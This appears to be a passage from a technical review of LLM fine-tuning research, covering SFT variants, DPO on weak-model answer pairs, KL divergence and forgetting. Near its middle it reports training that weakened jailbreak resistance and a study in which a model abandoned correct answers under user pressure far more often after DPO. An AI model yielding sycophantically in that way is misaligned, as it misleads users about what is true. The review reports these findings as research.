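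DFT fails when the demonstrations contain facts the model hasn't learned, because it gives almost no weight to facts to which the model assigns a low probability. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from search users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1 percent.

Other variants control the size of the update differently. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far a single update can move the model, as PPO does, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) ties the reweighting to the base model for stability. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the problem to the examples rather than the loss, and reports that unmodified SFT already generalizes well when the prompts are varied and the demonstrations include the reasoning.

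*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on three Qwen models. DFT again far outperformed SFT in mathematics, scoring 34.7 percent against 20.0 on Qwen3-4B-Base. But the same model did worse on programming tasks with DFT than with SFT, scoring 40.0 against 45.7.

Li and colleagues also noted that the reweighting methods they compared all multiply a token's loss by a number that is zero or positive, so an example can raise the probability of its own token or leave it alone, but never lower it. Their own method runs ordinary SFT first, freezes the change it made to the model, and trains small gates that can weaken, strengthen or reverse that change for each token. The gates are trained only to make the model's predictions more confident, which requires no rejected answers. The method beat DFT in mathematics on all three models, by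 1.9 to 6.1 points, though Li and colleagues chose the range of each gate by its score on the test benchmarks, which biases the result in the method's favor. The best ranges for mathematics included negative values, which let the gates undo part of what the model had learned from its demonstrations.

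## The case for training on the difference between two answers

Geng and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, argue that the quality of the good answers does not limit what a model can learn, so answers from a weaker model can still help a stronger one. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, after the quality gap, or delta, between the good answer and the worse one.

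### Two conditions

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the utility of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, for instance how much people like it. Geng and colleagues claim that there are natural preference pairs that meet two conditions for a given model $M$:

1. Low absolute utility: the preferred answer is no better than what $M$ can already produce, so SFT on it hurts the model or at best does nothing.
2. Extrapolated gain: preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the level of the preferred answer.

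If $M(x)$ is the model's answer before preference training and $M'(x)$ its answer afterwards, the claim amounts to

$$\mu(x, M'(x)) > \mu(x, M(x)) \ge \mu(x, y^+) > \mu(x, y^-)$$

The claim is that useful pairs exist, so a single clear example would prove it, even if other pairs fail to help. Its practical value depends on how common the useful pairs are and whether developers can recognize them in advance.

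The intuition is that a pair of answers shows a direction of improvement. A strong model may already write better replies to a nervous speaker than two weak models do. But if the better of the two weak replies is the warmer one, the strong model can still learn to be warmer, and end up warmer than either. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea earlier, training a larger model using the difference between a small model before and after it had learned human preferences.

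### Weak answers from an old dataset

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that scored above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The best model left was Vicuna-33B, from 2023. They then trained two newer Llama models, both with higher Arena scores than Vicuna-33B, on the remaining data. One run used SFT on the preferred answers and the other used DPO on the pairs. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, truthfulness, coding and instruction following.

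| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT did much more harm than DPO did good. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT lowered the 8B model's win rate from 24.9 to 8.9 percent, while DPO raised it from 24.9 to 26.3 percent. Larger training steps may explain some of the harm, since the smallest learning rate Geng and colleagues tried for SFT was larger than the largest they tried for DPO.

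### Counting bold headings

Answer quality is hard to measure, so in the next experiment Geng and colleagues defined an answer's utility as its number of bold section headings, which a program can count. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write answers with exactly two, three or nine headings, checked the counts automatically, and trained the same model on those answers. On new prompts that asked for bold sections without giving a number, the original model wrote 5.9 headings on average.

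| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the model's heading count towards three. DPO with those same answers preferred over answers with two headings raised the count far above any in the data. Reversing the pairs reduced it to about one, and pairs with equal counts left it almost unchanged. These controls show that the direction of the difference determined the result, rather than a tendency of DPO to add headings whatever the data.

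The experiment is the clearest demonstration of the hypothesis, but it also shows that training on contrasts can push a quality too far. In one sample answer, the number of headings rose from 5 to 89 because the model had put nearly every word in bold as a separate heading. This was an enormous improvement by the experiment's definition, but it ruined the answer for a reader. A pair of answers with three headings and two is evidence that three is better than two, but not that 10 is better than three. SFT on answers with three headings trains the model to produce three, while DPO on such pairs trains it to produce more, and the only limits on the increase are the fading weight in DPO's loss and the choice of when to stop training. Like headings, most qualities that people want from an answer, such as detail, caution or warmth, become faults in excess.

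### A model's own answers against a smaller model's

A third experiment again used general quality, but its preferred answers were no better than the model's own. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and its answers became the preferred ones. The rejected answers came from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both models always chose the most likely next token, so the preferred answers were exactly what the 8B model would normally have written.

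SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO, which trained the model to prefer those answers to a smaller model's, raised the average to 64.3, while DPO with the pairs reversed gave 63.2. Some labels were wrong because the smaller model sometimes gave the better answer, but the correct labels evidently had more effect.

On general benchmarks, the 8B model gained 0.6 points in the UltraFeedback experiment and 0.4 in this one. Only the 3B model gained more than a point. Geng and colleagues give a single score for each condition, with no estimate of variation between runs, so these gains alone would be weak evidence. The consistent order of the results is more convincing, with DPO scoring above the starting model and SFT and the reversed pairs scoring below it.

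### A full recipe without strong models

Geng and colleagues found much larger gains in an experiment on the scale of a real training pipeline. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model from Tülu 3's SFT stage, and kept the project's preference prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates. They dropped the GPT-4o judge and the models that had generated the original answers, some of which had 70 billion parameters or more. One small model generated all the preferred answers, and the next smaller model in the same family generated all the rejected ones. Generating the answers took about 6 percent of the original computation.

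They tried three pairs of models. The table shows the average score on 11 benchmarks and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both scores are given for the model that wrote the preferred answers and for the 8B model after DPO.

| Preferred / rejected answers | Average, writer | Average, after DPO | GSM8K, writer | GSM8K, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 57.2 | | 76.0 |
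| Qwen 2.5 1.5B / 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B / 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B / 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | 63.0 | | 84.2 |

The best of the three matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated its preferred answers lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Its 0.4-point lead means little, because Geng and colleagues report the best of five random seeds for this model, and the Tülu 3 project also chose its model from several runs.

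In the best result, some of the 8B model's gain on MATH, a set of competition problems, may come from imitating better solutions. DPO raised its score from 31.2 to 42.6, but Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred answers, scored 63.1, though the two models were about equally good on average. The pair of 1.5B and 0.5B models gives stronger evidence for the hypothesis. The 1.5B model was 11.4 points worse than the 8B model on average and 9.8 points worse on GSM8K, yet training the 8B model to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to the 0.5B model's raised its scores by 2.1 and 3.8 points.

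In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about this work, Geng and Lambert (2026) add the matching SFT results for the Llama pair. The 8B model started with a GSM8K score of 76.0. SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered the score to 70.3, and SFT on the 1B model's answers lowered it to 46.4, but DPO on the contrast between the two sets of answers raised it to 81.5.

Geng and colleagues then varied the labelling method, the training algorithm and the starting model. GPT-4o's labels for the best set of pairs matched the size-based labels 80.5 percent of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly lower than training on the size-based ones. Training on the same pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, gave 62.4. With OLMo-2-7B-SFT as the starting model, the average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own, more expensive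 preference data.

### How large the gap needs to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs of models. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, always marking the larger model's answers as preferred, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all 21. To measure the gaps between models, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale.

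Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although it was built in a completely different way. The plateau may help explain why Pan and colleagues saw little benefit from widening the gap when the preferred answers stayed the same. Training on answers from the 1.5B and 0.5B models worked less well than their gap would predict, probably because the preferred answers were much weaker than the 8B model's own.

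Two datasets made the model worse. Both paired the best preferred answers available, from the 72B model, with rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. The 72B model's answers helped when the rejected ones came from even smaller models, so the quality of the preferred answers can't explain the harm. Geng and colleagues observed that both answers became less likely during these two runs (likelihood displacement). They suggest that this is especially damaging when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

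On the same 21 datasets, SFT improved the 8B model only when the answers came from a stronger model, and the gain kept growing with that model's strength. With DPO, better preferred answers made little further difference once they were about as good as the 8B model's own. The best DPO run with preferred answers from the 3B model improved the 8B model more than SFT on answers from the 72B model did. This comparison may understate the benefit of SFT, because the starting checkpoint had already been trained on human-written and GPT-4o answers and may have had less left to gain from imitation.

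### The geometry of two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler learner, in which the effect follows from geometry. The learner assigns one of two labels to each input $x$, a point in $d$ dimensions drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary $x$ lies. Each model has its own boundary, described by a perpendicular vector $\theta$, and $\theta^*$ is the vector for the correct boundary. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80 percent accuracy, 54 degrees gives 70 percent and 72 degrees gives 60 percent.

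There are three models: a student $\theta_0$, a preferred teacher $\theta_c$ and a less accurate, rejected teacher $\theta_r$. For every input, training raises the log-probability that the student gives to the preferred teacher's label and lowers the log-probability that it gives to the rejected teacher's label. If the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel exactly, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. Averaged over all inputs, each step moves the student in the same direction,

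$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

however far training has already gone. With exact averages, the student travels along a straight line.

To see whether the line leads towards $\theta^*$, scale all vectors to length one and split each teacher into a correct part along $\theta^*$ and an error at right angles to it. The size of the correct part, $\alpha$, is the cosine of the teacher's angle to $\theta^*$:

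$$v = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

The first term points towards the correct answer whenever the preferred teacher is the more accurate of the two, even if both are poor. The second term is the difference between their errors, so any error they share cancels out.

The remaining error matters only if it makes the student's own error worse. If $e_0$ is the student's error, small steps along the line help when

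$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The theorem states that if $\kappa$ is positive and the dimension is high enough, a suitable number of small steps on random batches will, with high probability, improve the student. It may already be better than both teachers.

Geng and colleagues, however, draw the teachers at random from all models of a given accuracy, so the teachers' errors are unrelated. Their proof that most pairs of teachers help relies on random directions in a high-dimensional space being almost at right angles to one another, rather than on shared errors. The inner product in the second term is then close to zero, and the first term decides the sign. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough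 for at least 90 percent of teacher pairs to help.

They may help only slightly. If the three errors are exactly at right angles to one another, moving the student along $v$ raises its accuracy from 80 percent to at most 80.2 percent. The gain is gone at about twice the best distance, and if training continues indefinitely, accuracy falls to 57 percent, worse than either teacher. This happens because the two teachers' errors add up rather than cancel, and the student eventually absorbs them. As with the bold headings, the direction is right at first, but training moves the student too far along it.

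If both teachers err in the same direction, almost all of their error cancels, and the vector $v$ lies only 27 degrees from $\theta^*$. A student that follows $v$ indefinitely then ends at 85 percent, and one that stops at the best moment reaches about 87 percent. Two language models from the same family, trained on similar text, probably share many of their errors. These shared errors may explain the large gains in practice better than the random teachers of the proof do, although nobody has measured them in this way.

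The theorem leaves out much of what happens in a language model. Its learner is a linear classifier with two labels, and its loss has neither DPO's reference model nor its fading weight. The right number of steps depends on $\kappa$, which can't be calculated without already knowing the correct answer. The theorem also doesn't predict the plateau at 0.55 or the harmful pairs with the 72B model. Finally, real teachers are not random. If the preferred teacher shares one of the student's faults and the rejected teacher doesn't, the second term of $\kappa$ counts against the student, and training can make that fault worse.

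### Later tests

A large open project soon adopted the idea for the family of models described in *Olmo 3* (2025). The developers first tried more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, but this made their model worse. They then used DPO, with answers from the same Qwen model as preferred and answers from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. In the 7B reasoning model, the DPO stage raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 57.6 to 62.7, and on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 67.8 to 75.1. The score on the easier MATH benchmark fell from 94.4 to 92.4. Qwen3 32B is not a weak teacher for a 7B model, so this tests only the part of the hypothesis that says the contrast can help after imitation has stopped helping. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Hugging Face had already used a very similar method for its SmolLM3 model.

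In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems with solutions from two small, weak models, s1-7B and s1-3B. SFT on s1-7B's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse. DPO on pairs of solutions from the two models improved it about as much as DPO on solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, where a checker had confirmed which final answers were correct.

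They then replaced the preferred model with stronger and stronger ones and kept s1-3B as the rejected model. Scores in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed, but scores in science and programming rose steadily. Because the rejected model stayed the same, the preferred answers improved as the gap widened, and either could explain the gains. Another result concerns the gap more directly. A judge model rated both solutions in each pair on criteria such as how well each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in ratings worked as well as or better than training on the full set of 16,500.

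In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with Qwen3-8B and three pairs of weaker models. The student's average on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the pair. They also checked how reliable model size is as a label for the better answer. Exactly one answer was correct in only about a fifth of the answer pairs. Among those pairs in the reasoning data, the larger model was right about 66 percent of the time, so about a third of these labels were wrong.

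The method failed with some pairs of models. One pair came from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to look up information with a simulated search engine. When Qwen3-8B was trained to prefer the 7B ZeroSearch model's answers to the 3B model's, its score on a test of multi-step questions fell by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had trained under different conditions and differed in more than ability.

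### Everything else that differs between two models

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the recipe in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026). They started with a preference dataset in which a judge model had ranked answers from many models, then regenerated all the answers with just two models. They trained six students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. The original data raised every student's average score, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. With pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the changes ranged from −3.0 to +1.6 points, and three of the six students got worse. OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the model for which the dataset was built, gained 4.8 points from the original data but lost an average of 0.1 points across five different pairs of models.

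Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models offers the student a shortcut. Suppose that a fraction $p_c$ of the larger model's answers have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and a fraction $p_r$ of the smaller model's answers have it. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess which answer is the preferred one with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

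Suppose one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, and a feature appears in 80 percent of the first model's answers and 40 percent of the second's. Choosing the answer that has the feature, and guessing at random when both or neither have it, picks the preferred answer 70 percent of the time. More data doesn't make the feature less predictive, because the same two models write every pair. When many models contribute answers and a judge ranks them, the feature appears sometimes in the preferred answer and sometimes in the rejected one, so it is a weaker predictor of which answer is preferred.

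The shortcuts were large. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82 percent of its pairs with the 0.6B model. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier given only the formatting of their answers to school mathematics problems still ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one 83 percent of the time. For another pair of models, it did so every time. During training, the students learned to rank the two-model pairs far more accurately than the judged ones, without a matching improvement on benchmarks.

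To test the explanation, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and used the models' benchmark results instead of a judge to decide which answer to prefer. Three of the four students did better with this data than with the average two-model dataset, but their gains of 0.5 to 2.0 points were well below the 2.6 to 3.8 points from the judged data. Variety therefore explains part of the difference, and the judge probably explains some of the rest.

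The results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data for two different students. Curci and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with the same Qwen 2.5 models or Tülu checkpoint. The shortcuts may also have been weaker in Geng and colleagues' data. In their best dataset, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 709 tokens against 777, so the student could not gain just by writing more. The Olmo 3 developers used both kinds of data in their general chat model and found that each added something to the other. Geng and Lambert nevertheless list length bias among the problems the project met.

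A student can also pick up differences that matter more than formatting. The average score of Geng and colleagues' best model on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5, compared with 87.3 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. Most of the drop came from jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The preferred answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which resists jailbreaks less well than the 1.5B model. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar effect in Olmo 3 7B. The model abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards, but only 0.6 percent when they trained it on the two-model pairs with the labels reversed.

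## The case that it matters most whose answers are used

In the experiments with pairs of weaker models, students picked up formatting habits and faults from the models that wrote the answers. A model that trains on its own answers avoids this and also practises in situations it will meet. Training on a teacher's answer teaches the model to choose each token after text the teacher wrote, but when the model later answers by itself, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an AI company that offers fine-tuning tools, gives compounding errors as a main drawback of imitation. If a model has a 1 percent chance at each step of leaving the paths that its teacher's answers cover, it has an 87 percent chance of leaving them within 200 steps.

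On the third view of what drives improvement, SFT and preference methods differ largely because of whether the model wrote the answers itself and how far training moves it from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues note, though, that answers from outside the model can teach behaviour it would not yet reliably produce. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers often improves behaviour in situations the model already reaches, although stronger guidance can also help it find lines of reasoning that were hard to reach before.

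### The two directions of KL divergence

Let $q$ be the distribution over answers that training aims for and $p$ the model's current distribution. The forward KL divergence averages over the target's answers, and the reverse KL divergence averages over the model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

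SFT minimizes the forward divergence, because its loss equals that divergence plus a constant when $q$ is the distribution of the training answers. RLHF minimizes the reverse divergence, because it maximizes an objective equal to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_r)$ plus a constant, where $\pi_r$ is the ideal model from the derivation of DPO.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B are equally good, and C is bad, so the target gives A and B 49 percent each and C 2 percent. The table compares two imperfect models with this target.

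| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Concentrated model | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

The forward divergence is lower for the spread-out model, even though it gives the bad answer 40 percent of the time, because the concentrated model almost never gives B. The reverse divergence is lower for the concentrated model because nearly everything it writes is good. Researchers call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the reverse direction does not penalize a model for good answers it never gives.

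A model that matches the target exactly has a divergence of zero in both directions, so the choice might seem unimportant for a large, flexible model. Tajwar and colleagues showed that it still affects the route. If each answer has its own raw score, one training step changes the scores in proportion to

$$\text{forward: } q(y) - p(y) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

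If a model gives answer A 30 percent of the time, B 5 percent and C 65 percent, the forward step (SFT) changes their scores by +0.19, +0.44 and −0.63, and the reverse step (reinforcement learning) changes them by +0.75, +0.21 and −0.96. SFT raises B most, the good answer the model rarely gives. Reinforcement learning raises A most, which the model already gives fairly often, because the factor $p(y)$ scales each change by how often the model gives that answer. Fine-tuning usually stops well before either divergence reaches zero, so these early differences can persist in the finished model.

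### Fresh samples and negative gradients, tested separately

RLHF combines fresh samples with a negative gradient, and SFT on a fixed dataset has neither. Tajwar and colleagues tested the two separately by including methods that have only one, such as repeated rejection sampling and DPO on a fixed dataset.

The first experiments used a toy problem in which each answer was 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and had a known reward. In one version, the starting model rarely gave the best answers. In the other, the best answers were close to its most likely ones. For the same total number of samples, the model learned faster when it drew small batches often than when it drew large batches and kept training on them as they went out of date. Out-of-date samples did much less harm in the second version.

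To test the negative gradient alone, the researchers switched to a fixed dataset. SFT on the best of several answers did worse than IPO, a close relative of DPO. SFT matched IPO when they added a loss term that lowered the probability of the rejected answers.

The next experiments used language models, with answer length as the reward. In one task, shorter answers were always better, although the starting model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best answers were closest to the dataset's average length of 203. A third task again rewarded short answers, but 95 percent of the answers in its preference data were cut short and only 5 percent were ordinary samples. PPO learned faster with batches of 64 or 128 samples than with 192 or 256 in the first task, and the advantage of fresh samples was even larger in the third. Batch size made little difference when the target was the average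 length. DPO did far better than SFT on the preferred answers in both short-answer tasks, but there was no real difference between them in the average-length task.

Finally, they used realistic preference data, with a separate reward model in place of human judges. DPO improved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model much more than SFT on the preferred answers did. For the Pythia model, fresher samples again led to higher rewards.

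They concluded from these results that fresh samples and negative gradients help most when good answers are unlikely under the starting model, and that SFT can be enough when good answers are already likely. They expect real preference training to fall mostly into the first case, partly because human judges tend to favour answers longer than the model normally writes. The rule doesn't extend to answers so unlikely that the model never samples them, because reinforcement learning then has nothing to reinforce.

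Combining the model's own samples with contrastive training also worked well. The model sampled new answers, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. On the short-answer tasks, the model learned faster and ended up performing better this way than with ordinary DPO or PPO. The reward model had learned from the same preference pairs that ordinary DPO used, so the method used no extra human judgements. The samples also didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model. PPO could take eight training steps on each batch with no loss of performance, although too much reuse harmed rejection sampling.

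### Forgetting and the distance from the starting model

Tajwar and colleagues measured how well a model learned the task it was trained on. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities it doesn't target, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Because a run that learns less also forgets less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach.

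As the model improved on the new task, its scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the other benchmarks.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on whether digits were even or odd. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so many different ways of answering were equally accurate. SFT used labels from one of these ways, chosen arbitrarily, while reinforcement learning could settle on any of them. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

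For both methods, forgetting could be predicted from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on the new task's prompts. A curve based on this divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, explained 93 percent, while measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained only 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, the curve explained 71 percent.

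If forgetting depends on distance, SFT should cause little forgetting when its answers lie close to the model's own behaviour. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which labels gave perfect accuracy with the least divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. These controls suggest that fixed answers from outside are not harmful in themselves, and that a model's own answers help because they are usually close to its existing behaviour.

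Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose that a model gives correct answer A 30 percent of the time, correct answer B 10 percent, and wrong answers otherwise. Filtering its own answers for correctness leaves 75 percent A and 25 percent B. This is the distribution of correct answers closest to the starting model, with a divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ of 0.92. SFT on a dataset that contains only B produces a model that is also always correct, but its divergence is 2.30. They proved that, under certain conditions, repeatedly filtering and refitting leads to the closest fully correct model. A real gradient step favours the more common answer, as in the earlier example, but even a model that ends up giving only A has a divergence of 1.20. The proof concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the opposite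 direction, so the theory does not fully explain the measurements.

Reinforcement learning also uses wrong answers, which could have been the real cause of its advantage. To check this, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own fresh answers | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
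| Fixed answers from outside | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce is SFT on the correct answers the model has just written. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like SFT, so forgetting depended on the source of the answers and hardly at all on the negative examples.

The comparison between the two on-policy methods is weaker evidence than it looks. When a model trains on its own fresh samples, subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, so apart from GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the two methods should move the model in the same direction on average. Raising the probability of the model's correct answers already lowers that of its wrong ones. The comparison between SFT and SimPO is more informative, but it covers only one task, and the wrong answers came from another model. Pushing down answers that a model would hardly ever write also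 has side effects, because probability tends to shift to whatever was already most likely.

### Why mode-seeking seemed to predict the opposite

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used only correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B gained on the task it trained on and how many it lost on average on the others, which included competition mathematics and two safety tests.

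| Training task | SFT, gain / loss | REINFORCE, gain / loss | GRPO, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that here used a reward of one for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, with no baseline. It caused little forgetting, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that negative examples are not needed to prevent it. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval. In one extreme case, SFT on Countdown cut the 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate from 41.6 percent to zero, while after reinforcement learning it was 42.0 percent.

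The usual account of KL divergence suggests the opposite. If reinforcement learning concentrates on a single peak, it should lose old abilities as it gains a new one, while SFT, which covers every peak, should keep them. Chen and colleagues reproduced that prediction in a simulation. The target had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and the model was a single bell curve that started on the old peak. By the time the model had gained 0.9 of the possible overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

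The order changed when Chen and colleagues gave the model two peaks of its own, one on the old knowledge and a second some way from the new task. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new target and left the first largely in place. Forward KL first stretched the second peak and then drew probability from the old one to cover the target, losing 0.12 of the overlap. A lower learning rate prevented this loss, but then the model failed to reach the new peak. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, with its many separate abilities, resembles the two-peaked model more closely. The model also began to forget under reinforcement learning when they placed the new target further away, so the method's protection against forgetting depends on the model having a suitable peak near the target.

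*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) develops a similar theory in which the target for SFT is only the new behaviour, while the target for reinforcement learning is a mixture of new and old. Under these assumptions, SFT at its optimum abandons the old behaviour completely, but if a fraction of the training data shows the old behaviour, the model retains it in that proportion. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as on the direction of the divergence. Some of SFT's disadvantage in these theories therefore comes from its training data.

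### Own answers have to stay fresh

SFT on correct answers from the starting model did not prevent forgetting, so the source of the answers cannot be the only thing that matters. After training on MMLU in this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it trained on answers from the 70B model and 0.3 with GRPO. When Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached about the same accuracy as before with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

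Thinking Machines found that SFT on a model's own unfiltered answers could still damage it. Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. In theory, the average update on such data is zero at the start. Thinking Machines suggests the damage happens because each batch differs slightly from the average, so training shifts the model and the fixed answers gradually become off-policy.

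The results with stale answers fit less well with the idea that distance determines forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. After MMLU training, Qwen 2.5 1.5B diverged less with its own old answers than with the 70B model's (3.0 against 9.2), but it lost more on other tasks (14.0 points against 11.9).

### Later tests of the distance rule

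Other researchers have found mixed support for the rule. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models became less safe and less helpful as fine-tuning on school mathematics moved them further from their starting point, although larger models declined less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each correlation is based on only six runs.

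A more practical test is to restrain SFT directly. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a KL penalty to SFT and mixes in data that stand in for the model's earlier training data. The best combination learned the new material as well as ordinary fine-tuning did and reduced forgetting more than sevenfold. This supports the view that SFT on outside answers need not cause much forgetting.

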